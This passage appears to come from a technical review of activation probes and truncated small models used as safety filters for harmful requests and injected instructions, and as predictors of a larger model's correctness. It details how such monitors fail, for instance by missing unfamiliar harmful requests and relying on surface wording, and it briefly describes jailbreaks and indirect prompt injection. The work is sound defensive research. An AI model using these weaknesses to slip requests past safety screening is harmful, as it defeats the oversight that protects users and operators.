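A longer version of *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* tests Llama 1B, a separately trained model, as the surrogate for Llama 8B. Its activations have a different length from Llama 8B's, so it needed an extra linear layer and an extra stage of training. It performed worse than the surrogate made from Llama 8B's own layers. Llama 1B is also much smaller, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of shared layers.

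For Llama 70B, the grafted encoder scored 65.4% on SEED-Bench, compared with 63.6% when Yue and colleagues trained the full language model on images in the usual way. It did worse on some other tests, including GQA, a set of questions about images, where it scored 51.9% against 62.4%. The largest reduction in training came from using the encoder as a starting point for training the full model, which then needed only 20% of the usual data. Total training time on 128 graphics processors fell by about 45%, from 34.79 to 19.17 hours.

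The surrogate is a better source of the target's early activations than of its answers. The 37B version scored 80.8% on MMLU, close to the full model's 82.6%. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation, it scored only 70.4%, compared with 86.9% for the full model. It is also large for a surrogate, and Qwen2.5 72B, where the transition comes later, would need one with 56 billion parameters.

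An operator who only wants to read early activations could drop the translator and final layer and stop running the target partway through. This would give the target's exact activations but take much more computation than a separate small model. For a 500-token prompt, the first 20 of the 70B model's 80 layers take about 18 trillion operations, roughly 70 times as many as the first four layers of Llama 3.2 1B. If the target is going to process the prompt anyway, getting those activations takes no extra computation.

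## Detecting harmful requests with truncated small models

Harmfulness is a property of the request, so a filter doesn't need the activations of the model that will answer it. A separate small model, cut off after its first few layers, could process each request first and hold back those that look dangerous. Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) built classifiers of this kind in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* and found that they outperformed GPT-4o. In later experiments, many similar probes missed most of the harmful requests in datasets they weren't trained on.

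### Layer Enhanced Classification

Sawtell and colleagues call their method Layer Enhanced Classification. They take a pretrained model, remove its output step and every layer after a chosen one, and train a linear classifier on the vector the remaining layers produce. They leave the model's weights unchanged and, unlike Jin and colleagues, add no instruction about the property to the prompt.

Their smallest general-purpose model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, has 24 layers and activations with 896 entries. The classifier therefore has 896 weights and one offset, or 897 parameters. The paper describes it as penalised logistic regression, but the software it names fits a ridge classifier, which codes the two labels y as 1 and −1 and minimises

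Σ (y − w · h − b)² + 10 · ‖w‖²

An input counts as positive if w · h + b is above zero. With five training examples, infinitely many choices of the 896 weights would fit the labels exactly, and the penalty on ‖w‖² determines the choice by favouring small weights.

Sawtell and colleagues tested classifiers on two tasks. In content safety, the classifier decides whether a message is harmful or otherwise inappropriate. In prompt injection, it decides whether a user is trying to change the behaviour that a chatbot's operator set in the system prompt, the chatbot's standing instructions. Each task had 5,000 examples, with about 1,700 reserved for testing. They trained the classifiers on samples of 5 to 3,000 of the remaining examples and scored them by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size.

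They also applied the method to three models that other developers had already trained for these tasks: two sizes of Meta's Llama Guard 3, for content safety, and ProtectAI's version of DeBERTa v3, for prompt injection. The table gives the highest F1 each truncated model reached with any number of training examples. A dash marks a combination they don't report.

| Model | Layers kept | Relative depth | Content safety | Prompt injection |
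|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1 of 24 | 0.04 | – | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 5 of 24 | 0.21 | 0.95 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12 of 24 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24 of 24 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 4 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.94 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 7 of 16 | 0.44 | 0.96 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 16 of 16 | 1.00 | 0.94 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9 of 32 | 0.28 | 0.95 | – |
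| Llama Guard 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | 0.96 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 32 of 32 | 1.00 | 0.94 | – |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v3 | 8 of 12 | 0.67 | – | 0.98 |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v3 | 12 of 12 | 1.00 | – | 0.94 |

Sawtell and colleagues emphasise that performance peaks in the middle layers, at 50% to 75% of the depth. But where they report a score for an early layer, it is at most 0.02 below the best layer's score. The first five layers of Qwen 2.5 0.5B classify content safety as well as all 24, and a single layer is nearly enough to detect prompt injection. Sawtell and colleagues attribute this to local features of the text that the network represents early.

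The layers differ more in how many training examples the classifier needs. On prompt injection, the classifier needed 900 examples to beat GPT-4o when it used layer 1, but only 55 when it used layer 12. On content safety, 15 examples were enough with either layer 5 or layer 12.

GPT-4o scored 0.82 on content safety and 0.92 on prompt injection. It was one of the most capable general-purpose models in 2024, but these results don't show how truncated models would compare with newer ones. The comparison also favored the classifiers, because they had been trained on examples from the same datasets and GPT-4o had not. They had the same advantage over Llama Guard, whose own outputs scored 0.65 (1B) and 0.71 (8B).

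The truncated models take very little compute. Based on the parameter counts in the paper, each layer of Qwen 2.5 0.5B has about 15 million parameters, so five layers need about 150 million operations per token, roughly 0.1% of what Llama 3.3 70B needs.

### When the source gives away the label

All the safe examples for content safety came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and all the unsafe ones came from SALAD, a collection of harmful requests. A classifier could score perfectly by recognising which collection a message came from. If people chatting with a bot write more loosely than the compilers of a safety benchmark, style alone might be enough to tell the two apart. The test examples came from the same two collections, so the test couldn't reveal this shortcut.

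A model's activations make it easy to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a linear classifier to tell which of 17 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time using the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Nothing in the design of Sawtell and colleagues' study prevented their classifiers from relying on the source, although Fomin's result doesn't prove that they did.

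Part of their experiment avoids the problem. They also trained classifiers to sort messages into 66 categories, one safe and 65 unsafe. All the unsafe messages come from SALAD, so their source can't help a classifier tell the unsafe categories apart. Qwen 2.5 0.5B had an F1 of 0.72 at layer 5 and 0.73 at layer 24, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o. Half of the examples were safe, so if the F1 on those was about 0.95, the average over the unsafe ones would be about 0.49. That is still far better than guessing among 65 categories, and suggests that the early layers carry information about the subject of a harmful request.

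The prompt-injection examples came from a single dataset, so a classifier couldn't infer the label from the source. But the training and test texts shared a style, and Sawtell and colleagues compared their classifiers only with other models, not with a baseline that uses only surface features of the text. The lack of such a baseline matters most for the score of 0.96 at layer 1.

Scores on familiar data also depend heavily on the dataset. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a small neural network that takes Llama 3.1 8B's activations as input reached an F1 of 99.1% on WildJailbreak but 83.5% on AEGIS, another set of labelled prompts.

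### Probes on unfamiliar datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the source of the examples changes. They used seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. For each, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, on the last token's activation after the last layer. The harmless training examples were instructions from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

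Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out examples from the same datasets, but fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on two new collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. With Llama 3.1 8B and BeaverTailsEval, the probe caught 29.0% of HarmBench and 41.7% of AdvBench. With Gemma 3 27B and ForbiddenQuestions, it caught none of HarmBench and 1.2% of AdvBench. Larger models were no more reliable than smaller ones.

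These results are worse than guessing, which would catch half. The probes labelled nearly everything unfamiliar as harmless, including 79% to 95% of the instructions in Dolly, a new harmless dataset. Some of the failure may therefore come from the threshold rather than the activations. Both new harmful collections contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the share of requests that score above the threshold. A bad threshold hid a good ranking in one of Jin and colleagues' sentiment probes, and the same could be true here. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show whether it is. An operator with a fixed threshold would have missed the harmful requests either way.

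For three of the models, they also compared layers by training on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval and testing on AdvBench. Each cell gives the accuracy (in %) on data similar to the training data, then on AdvBench.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2, then 24.0 | 99.7, then 38.4 | 99.6, then 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9, then 23.3 | 99.6, then 31.7 | 99.5, then 41.7 |
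| Qwen 2.5 14B | 97.1, then 32.5 | 99.9, then 46.0 | 99.6, then 43.4 |

Wang and colleagues stress that every layer fails, but the first layer is 10 to 18 points behind the last on AdvBench, compared with 2 to 5 points on familiar data. Testing on familiar data therefore understates the gap between early and late layers. The comparison omits the layers between the first and the middle, including the part of the network that Sawtell and colleagues' five-layer classifier uses.

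### Word counts and rewritten requests

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns. They first compared them with Naive Bayes, a classifier that uses only how often words or short phrases (n-grams) occur in each class:

odds of harmful = prior odds × Π [P(v | harmful) / P(v | harmless)]

The product runs over the n-grams v in the text. Suppose both classes are equally common, "how to" is three times as frequent in the harmful training texts as in the harmless ones, "bomb" is twenty times as frequent, and the other n-grams are equally frequent in both. The odds that "How to make a bomb" is harmful are then 60 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

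On familiar datasets, Naive Bayes reached accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95, so it matched nearly all of the probes' success there without a language model. This shows that the datasets are easy to separate by their words, but not that the probes use the same words. Wang and colleagues ran this comparison only on familiar data, and Naive Bayes might do even worse than the probes on AdvBench.

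Wang and colleagues then tested whether the probes detect harm. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with harmless content while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the new versions as harmful, depending on the model and the datasets. The toy Naive Bayes classifier would make the same mistake. If "bread" is half as frequent in the harmful texts as in the harmless ones, the odds are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to 1, which still favours "harmful".

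Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to paraphrase the harmless versions without their instructional phrasing. The probes now classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, and the researchers conclude that the probes depend on instructional patterns. They found that the probes also depend on trigger words, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of questions that contain alarming words, as in "How to kill a Python process".

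The paraphrase result is the weakest of these. Probes that label most unfamiliar text harmless will do well on any unfamiliar text that is harmless. A better test would have been to paraphrase the original harmful requests in the same way and check whether the probes still caught them. Another flaw is that GPT-4o was told to prefer replacement words that sound or look like the originals, which can produce odd sentences unlike anything a user would write.

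Even so, there is strong evidence that the probes relied on surface patterns in this setting, where each probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset with at most 500 examples per dataset. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B whether requests were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench requests as harmful and almost never classified harmless instructions as harmful. The models therefore had information about harmfulness that the probes did not use.

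### Broader training data

Two datasets may be too few to generalize from. Fomin combined 18 datasets, with 105,000 examples in total, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a request to get past a model's safeguards), prompt injections and ordinary messages. He merged two of the datasets, leaving 17, then held out each in turn and trained a linear probe on the other 16.

With this change, his probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 90.8% of AdvBench without having trained on it, compared with 15.2% or 41.7% for Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model. On HarmBench it caught 42.8%, compared with 7.5% or 29.0%. The gain may not come entirely from the data, because the classifiers also differed in type.

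A large gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets remained, and it was widest for the two smallest models:

| Model | AUC, familiar datasets | AUC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |

Small reader models do as well as large ones until the data changes, then do worse. Both small models are Qwens, so some of the difference may come from model family rather than size, and a partial test on Llama 3.3 70B gave 0.910, no better than Llama 3.1 8B. Averages also hide extreme cases. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks on AI agents, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

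Fomin tried seven ways of making the probes rely less on which dataset an example came from, including reweighting the examples and removing the activation directions that identify the dataset. None raised average accuracy on held-out datasets by more than 0.7 points. Removing the dataset directions lowered it by 1.75 points, with detection improving by 21 points on one dataset and falling by 34 on another. These directions seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing them also removes some of the information used to detect attacks.

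More varied training data does not reliably help guard models either, which are language models trained to classify unsafe content. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that it improved detection of some kinds of unseen failure, such as scheming, but barely changed or even worsened detection of others.

Compared with existing guard models, Fomin's probe did well on some kinds of attack but badly on plain harmful requests. At a threshold where it flagged 3.7% of harmless messages, the probe caught 64.7% of harmful requests, while LlamaGuard caught 97.4% and flagged 3.0% of harmless messages. On jailbreaks, the probe caught 59.5% and LlamaGuard caught 28.9%.

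Asking the model to classify a message before reading its activations can recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended such an instruction to the message and read the activation at the end of the instruction. Averaged over nine held-out datasets with malicious examples, AUC rose by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B, but only 0.6 on Qwen 3.5 9B. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin therefore attribute the gain to the classification format, and say they do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

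Both experiments use late layers. An appended instruction can help only if the layers left after truncation can process it well enough to change their output, which is doubtful for the first five layers of a small model.

### How early harmful intent becomes readable

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports the most favourable results for early layers. Its detector needs no training; it starts from a few words about weapons and violence and uses the signs of the entries in the last token's activation. On eight models, including Pythia 1.4B, it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99 within the first 12% of the model's depth. When the harmless prompts used violent wording, such as "kill a runaway process", the AUC was 0.86 to 0.95 by 19% of the depth on seven models and 0.79 on the eighth.

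The paper concludes that probes can detect intent this early, and not only the charged word. A simpler explanation would also fit. "Process" is an unusual object for that word, so an early layer that combines the two words may not need to represent what the user wants. The result is compatible with the false alarms that Wang and colleagues found on XSTest, because false alarms depend on the threshold that the probes learned from other data, and AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

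Detecting disguised requests seems to require deeper layers. Sawtell and colleagues used SALAD's basic requests, which aren't altered to get past filters. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained probes on a version of SALAD that includes altered requests, and the probes' accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. The two experiments also used different models and probes, which may explain part of the difference in results.

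*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar progression. Its method learns a "harm direction" for each layer and measures how far the last token's activation points along it. This value rises steadily through the network for harmful prompts, but stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. According to the paper, surface form appears in early layers and intent becomes clear in later ones, so the values across all layers are more informative than the value at any single layer. A truncated model would provide only the values from the early layers.

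Truncation can still save computation on harder tasks, but less of it. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) probed Qwen3 4B for harmful behaviour in records of an AI agent's actions. F1, averaged over the classes, peaked at 80.9% after layer 22 of 36 and was 79.0% at the last layer. Dropping the layers after the peak would save about 39% of the computation, compared with about 79% for the five-layer Qwen classifier.

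### Injected instructions

AI agents read emails, web pages and other outside content, where an attacker can plant instructions. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes to detect such instructions in eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They labelled each point where the agent was about to respond, marking it positive if the latest piece of outside content contained an attack, whether or not the agent obeyed it. The label therefore describes the input, as a harmfulness label does.

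The data came from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents. The probes were trained on eight combinations of task environment, attack and system prompt. In the strictest test, all three were absent from the training data. Probes on the best layer of each model reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979, and the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B, had the highest score. A probe on Qwen3 8B reached 0.965 on examples from two other benchmarks.

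The best layer was within the first third of the network in three Qwen 3.5 models. It was layer 7 of 24 in the 2B version, layer 2 of 32 in the 9B version and layer 18 of 64 in the 27B version. In GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, it was layer 38 of 78, and in the remaining models it was later still. Dong and colleagues chose these layers by their scores on the strict test itself, so both the scores and the exact positions are a little optimistic. Neighbouring layers typically carried the signal too, so the early peaks are unlikely to be flukes.

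Injection probes may transfer to new data when harmfulness probes fail because the instructional phrasing that misled Wang and colleagues' probes is close to what an injection detector is supposed to find. Dong and colleagues compared the probes' scores with how strongly each model endorsed various statements about the input. In two of the Qwen models, the best match was the statement that a tool's output contained a directive about how to respond. An early layer could represent this without representing whether the directive was malicious. The main baseline, a set of random directions with an average AUROC of 0.46 to 0.59, doesn't test whether the words alone would predict injections as well as the probes do. The probes might also raise many false alarms for an agent that reads ordinary emails full of legitimate requests.

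Dong and colleagues also ran other models' records through Qwen3 8B and applied its existing probe, which detected injections about as well as each model's own probe. This supports using an open model to screen inputs for another model whose activations are inaccessible. However, Qwen3 8B's best layer was a late one. The early-layer result came from a different model, Qwen 3.5 2B, so neither result shows that a small model's early layers can screen a larger model's inputs.

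### A probe on the target or a separate small model

An operator who runs the target model can probe its activations instead of using a separate model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared the two options at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The test data included new ways of disguising harmful requests and 2,500 prompts that people had used to break a different system.

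The separate classifiers were smaller models of the same family, trained in full for the task. Running them would cost about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much as running the largest model. The probes were linear and read that largest model's intermediate activations. One averaged the activations of all the tokens. Another computed a score s_t for each token t, took a moving average and kept its highest value:

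m_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · m_(t−1)

Suppose every token in a 500-token prompt scores 0.02 except two adjacent tokens that score 0.9. The mean is about 0.02, but the moving average rises from 0.02 to 0.46 and then to 0.68 at those two tokens, so the dangerous passage stands out however long the prompt is.

The moving-average probe did better than the 2% classifier but worse than the 9% one, while the probe on averaged activations did worse than the 0.6% classifier. Retraining just the last layer of the large model matched the 25% classifier. Cunningham and colleagues measured performance only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, not with an ordinary AUROC.

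They also found that results on data like the training data understated the benefit of a large model. The large model with one retrained layer had a similar loss to much smaller classifiers on its training distribution, but did far better on the test data. This agrees with Fomin's comparison, in which small and large models differed only on held-out datasets.

Cunningham and colleagues note that their small classifiers might improve with longer training or with distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. They also withhold the true costs for commercial reasons and assign the moving-average probe an illustrative 0.1% of the large model's computation. A weak detector at that price can still be useful as a first stage that sends suspicious prompts to a stronger one:

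total cost = cost of first stage + f · cost of second stage

Here f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If a probe uses 0.1% of the target's compute and passes 5% of these prompts to a classifier as large as the target, the total is 5.1% of the target's compute. In the reported tests, the best two-stage systems used less than a tenth of the compute of the large classifier alone, without a significant loss in performance. Harmful prompts that the first stage misses never reach the second, so the first stage's threshold has to be low.

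Sawtell and colleagues' five-layer Qwen model would use about as much compute as that probe if the target had 70 billion parameters, and less than the smallest classifier in Anthropic's comparison. The moving-average probe beat that classifier even though the classifier had all its layers and was fully trained for the task. A truncated model with fixed weights would probably do worse than the classifier on the same test. Using a truncated model makes most sense when the target's activations are inaccessible, or when the operator wants to stop a request before the target starts processing it.

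## Predicting whether a larger model will answer correctly

Unlike harmfulness, correctness depends on which model answers the prompt. Most research on predicting correctness tests whether a model's activations on a prompt indicate whether its own answer will be correct. More recent work uses one model's activations to predict whether another model will answer correctly.

### Predicting a model's own behaviour

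In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to write an explanation before each answer. They trained linear probes on the prompt's last token, after layer 18 of 32, to predict which answer the model would give. When a probe was confident enough, they used its prediction instead of having the model write an explanation and answer.

The threshold for "confident enough" was the lowest probability above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on validation data were right. For example, if 85% of the predictions with a probability above 0.8 are right, and 90% of those above 0.9, the threshold is close to 0.9. Across 27 text-classification datasets, this method reduced inference costs by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4%.

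These probes predict which answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. When Ashok and May trained probes to detect wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, the probes' accuracy was close to random. They suggest that a probe can't detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it.

The two-option format may also have contributed, since a model that didn't know an answer would still be right about half the time. But guessing can't explain the whole failure. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest, a perfect detector of what it knows would still predict correctness with an AUROC of about 0.88.

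For the behaviours that probes could predict, probes on early layers did poorly, and whether middle or late layers worked best depended on the dataset. Token position also mattered on one reading-comprehension dataset, where probes on tokens from the first quarter of the question did little better than guessing and accuracy rose sharply at the final tokens. Early layers may work poorly because the last token's representation in those layers contains little information from the rest of the prompt.

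### A direction for correctness

Open-ended questions largely avoid the problem of lucky guesses. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used them to test six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the last-token activations of the questions that a model answered correctly (μ₁) and of those it answered incorrectly (μ₀). The difference between the averages gives a direction w, and each new question's score is its position along that direction:

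w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. With μ₁ = (3, 1) and μ₀ = (1, 1), w is (2, 0) and μ is (2, 1). A question whose activation is (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, so it is just on the "correct" side.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used 10,000 trivia questions to choose the layer, testing every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones. Early layers generally performed poorly. AUROC stopped rising around the middle of the network, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end.

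They then trained on trivia questions at the best layer and tested on other kinds of question. As a baseline, they trained a logistic regression on text embeddings of the same questions, with the same labels. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models.

| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B, text embedding | Llama 3.1 8B, activations | Llama 3.3 70B, text embedding | Llama 3.3 70B, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
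| Trivia (as in training) | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.630 | 0.722 | 0.583 | 0.708 |
| Countries of cities | 0.663 | 0.732 | 0.672 | 0.880 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.528 | 0.858 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Olympic medals | 0.623 | 0.680 | 0.568 | 0.770 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.558 | 0.534 | 0.573 | 0.499 |

On familiar trivia, the text embedding did better than the activations for five of the six models, so a good score there doesn't require access to the model. On unfamiliar factual questions, the activations were usually better. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's competence that isn't in the question's wording. Part of the advantage could come from the classifier, since a difference of two averages is less likely to overfit the training questions than a logistic regression.

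The direction may represent confidence more than correctness. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, and those questions scored even lower along the direction than the ones the models got wrong. On GSM8K, whose problems take several steps to solve, the direction learned from trivia was nearly useless for every model, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60.

Probes may also need deeper layers for questions that require reasoning. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question consistently, measured by how much ten of its answers differed in meaning. Probes first reached an AUROC of 0.65 about 14 percentage points deeper in the network for reasoning questions than for factual recall questions (95% confidence interval 2 to 27 points). The test used only five depths, spaced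 a quarter of the network apart, so the average difference is about half the gap between neighbouring depths. Consistency is also different from correctness, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

### Difficulty for people and for models

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, looked at what kind of difficulty such probes detect. They used problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary school students, because its results show how hard each problem is for people. To measure how hard a problem is for a model, they sampled K answers and calculated

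estimated success rate = number of correct answers / K

K was 50 for the Qwen models and 5 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which ran at three levels of reasoning effort. Separate probes predicted human difficulty and the model's success rate. The table gives the rank correlation between prediction and label for these probes and for a baseline that uses only weighted word counts.

| Label and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
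|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, activations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, activations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The 1.5B model's representations predict difficulty for humans almost as well as the 7B model's do, and the two models' representations predict their own success rates equally well. This suggests that a small model is not obviously worse than a larger one for this kind of prediction, at least when each predicts its own success.

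Human difficulty was easier to decode than the model's success rate, but at every effort level of gpt-oss-20b, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. The correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as effort increased. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that each model encodes its own notion of difficulty, which differs from the human one.

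The results also suggest that success becomes harder to predict as a model reasons more. Part of the drop in correlation shown in the table may come from the labels. With five answers per problem, the success rate can take only six values, and at high effort the model solves 84% of the problems by majority vote. Many problems therefore share the top value, and no predictor can rank them against each other.

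Lugoloobi and colleagues also predicted whether the majority answer would be correct. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. About four fifths of that fall comes from AIME 2025, where the high-effort AUROC means very little because the model failed only two of the 30 problems. On MATH, a much larger set, AUROC barely changed (0.848 and 0.855). The AMC problems provide better evidence of a decline, from 0.79 to 0.69 on nearly 3,000 test problems.

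Probes trained and tested on GSM8K reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.77, so the activations contain some information about success on these problems. The failure that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues saw on GSM8K therefore seems to come largely from applying a direction learned on trivia to mathematics.

The best layers that Lugoloobi and colleagues list were all beyond the first third of the network. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the best layer ranged from 20 to 28, depending on the problems. In the 24-layer gpt-oss-20b, it ranged from 10 to 24. On MATH, linear probes on both Qwen2.5-Math models tended to improve with depth.

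### Using one model to predict another

Lugoloobi and colleagues also used their probes to choose a model for each question. On MATH, this router matched the 92% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high effort, at about 70% lower cost. But every candidate model had to process the question first so that its own probe could read its activations. The method therefore can't be used with commercial models that don't expose their activations.

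*LLM Router*, by a team at NVIDIA, avoids this by passing a separate reader's activations to a predictor trained on the target's past results. The target runs only after the router chooses it.

The first step is to choose a layer of the reader. For each target, the team sorted the training questions into those it answered correctly (class 1) and incorrectly (class 0), and calculated the Fisher separability of each layer:

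J = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (tr(Σ₁) + tr(Σ₀))

The numerator is the squared distance between the average activations of the two classes. In the denominator, tr(Σ) is the variance of a class's activations, summed over all entries. Suppose that at one layer the squared distance is 4 and the two variances are 3 and 5, so J = 4/(3 + 5) = 0.5. At another layer, the squared distance is larger, at 9, but so are the variances, at 14 and 16. J is then 9/(14 + 16) = 0.3, so the first layer is the better choice.

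J counts variance in every direction, including directions that don't help tell the classes apart, so a layer with a narrow but very reliable signal could have a low J. In practice, the layer selected using J was at least as good as those selected by the other rules in 16 of 18 combinations of reader and target pool, and was within 0.0003 AUC of the best rule's layer in the other two.

The next step shortens the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of entries along which the activations vary most. The main experiments keep the first 100 combinations. The router joins the shortened vectors selected for all the targets and feeds them to a small neural network (SharedTrunkNet), which outputs a probability of success for every target at once. The team trained ten copies of this network from different random starts and averaged the five best.

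To choose a model, the router balances the predicted probability of success p against the estimated cost C, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

score = λ · p − (1 − λ) · C

Suppose a cheap model has p = 0.7 and C = 0.1, and an expensive one has p = 0.8 and C = 0.9. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 0.30 and −0.05, so the router chooses the cheap model. With λ = 0.9, the scores are 0.62 and 0.63, so the router chooses the expensive one. The cost estimate uses each model's median answer length in training, because the length of the next answer isn't known in advance.

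### Activations against text-based routers

The team tested the router on three pools of target models. The frontier pool contains 11 large models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and uses 9,662 questions from ten benchmarks. The small pool contains 20 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The mixed pool contains nine models of different sizes, from gpt-oss-20b to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

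The baselines were text-based routers, which use only embeddings and other features of the question. On the frontier pool, SharedTrunkNet had a mean AUC of 0.856, compared with 0.804 for the best text-based router, a difference of 0.052 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.061). When each router chose the model with the highest predicted chance of success, the models SharedTrunkNet chose answered 76.1% of the questions correctly, and those the text-based router chose answered 73.5%. The best single model answered 65.4% correctly.

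This advantage depends heavily on the reader. The next table gives each reader's AUC when GPT-5 is the target, and its average over all 11 targets.

| Source of the features | GPT-5 as target | Average over 11 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.787 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.793 | 0.798 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.804 | 0.805 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.827 | 0.836 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.837 | 0.842 |
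| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.844 | 0.850 |
| Best text-based router | 0.792 | 0.804 |

The two smallest readers, gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron Nano 30B, have the lowest scores, and neither beats the text-based router on average. The comparison with the router is rough, because the readers' averages match cross-validated results for a linear probe, whereas the router is a neural network scored on separate test questions. Even so, a language model's activations don't seem to automatically predict success better than text does. Larger readers don't always score higher either, since Qwen 3.5 35B does better than both 120B readers.

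*LLM Router* falls well short of showing that a small model's early layers predict a larger model's success. It searched only the upper half of each reader's layers, and the readers had 20 to 122 billion parameters. For the small pool, every reader was larger than the models whose success it predicted.

The choice of layer within the upper half made little difference. Choosing by Fisher separability improved the average AUC by only 0.002 to 0.021 over picking a layer at random. This fits what Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found, that the signal stops improving around the middle, but it does not show how quickly the signal weakens in shallower layers.

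### Recognising the benchmark

A predictor can reach a high AUC on a mixture of benchmarks without estimating the difficulty of individual questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions from an easy benchmark and 20 of 100 from a hard one. A predictor that only identifies the benchmark gives every question from the easy benchmark the same high score and every question from the hard one the same low score. Its AUC is 0.85, counting ties as half.

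Activations make it easy to recognize which dataset an input comes from, as Fomin's dataset classifier showed. Text embeddings presumably do too, so this shortcut may better explain why all the AUCs are fairly high than why one method's are higher than the other's.

The NVIDIA team tested for this kind of dependence by removing Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, from the training data. On the exam's 1,225 held-out questions, SharedTrunkNet had a mean AUC of 0.637, while no text-based router exceeded 0.554. The activations therefore contain some information about which unfamiliar questions a model will get right, but much less than one would infer from the score of 0.882 on the full mixed pool.

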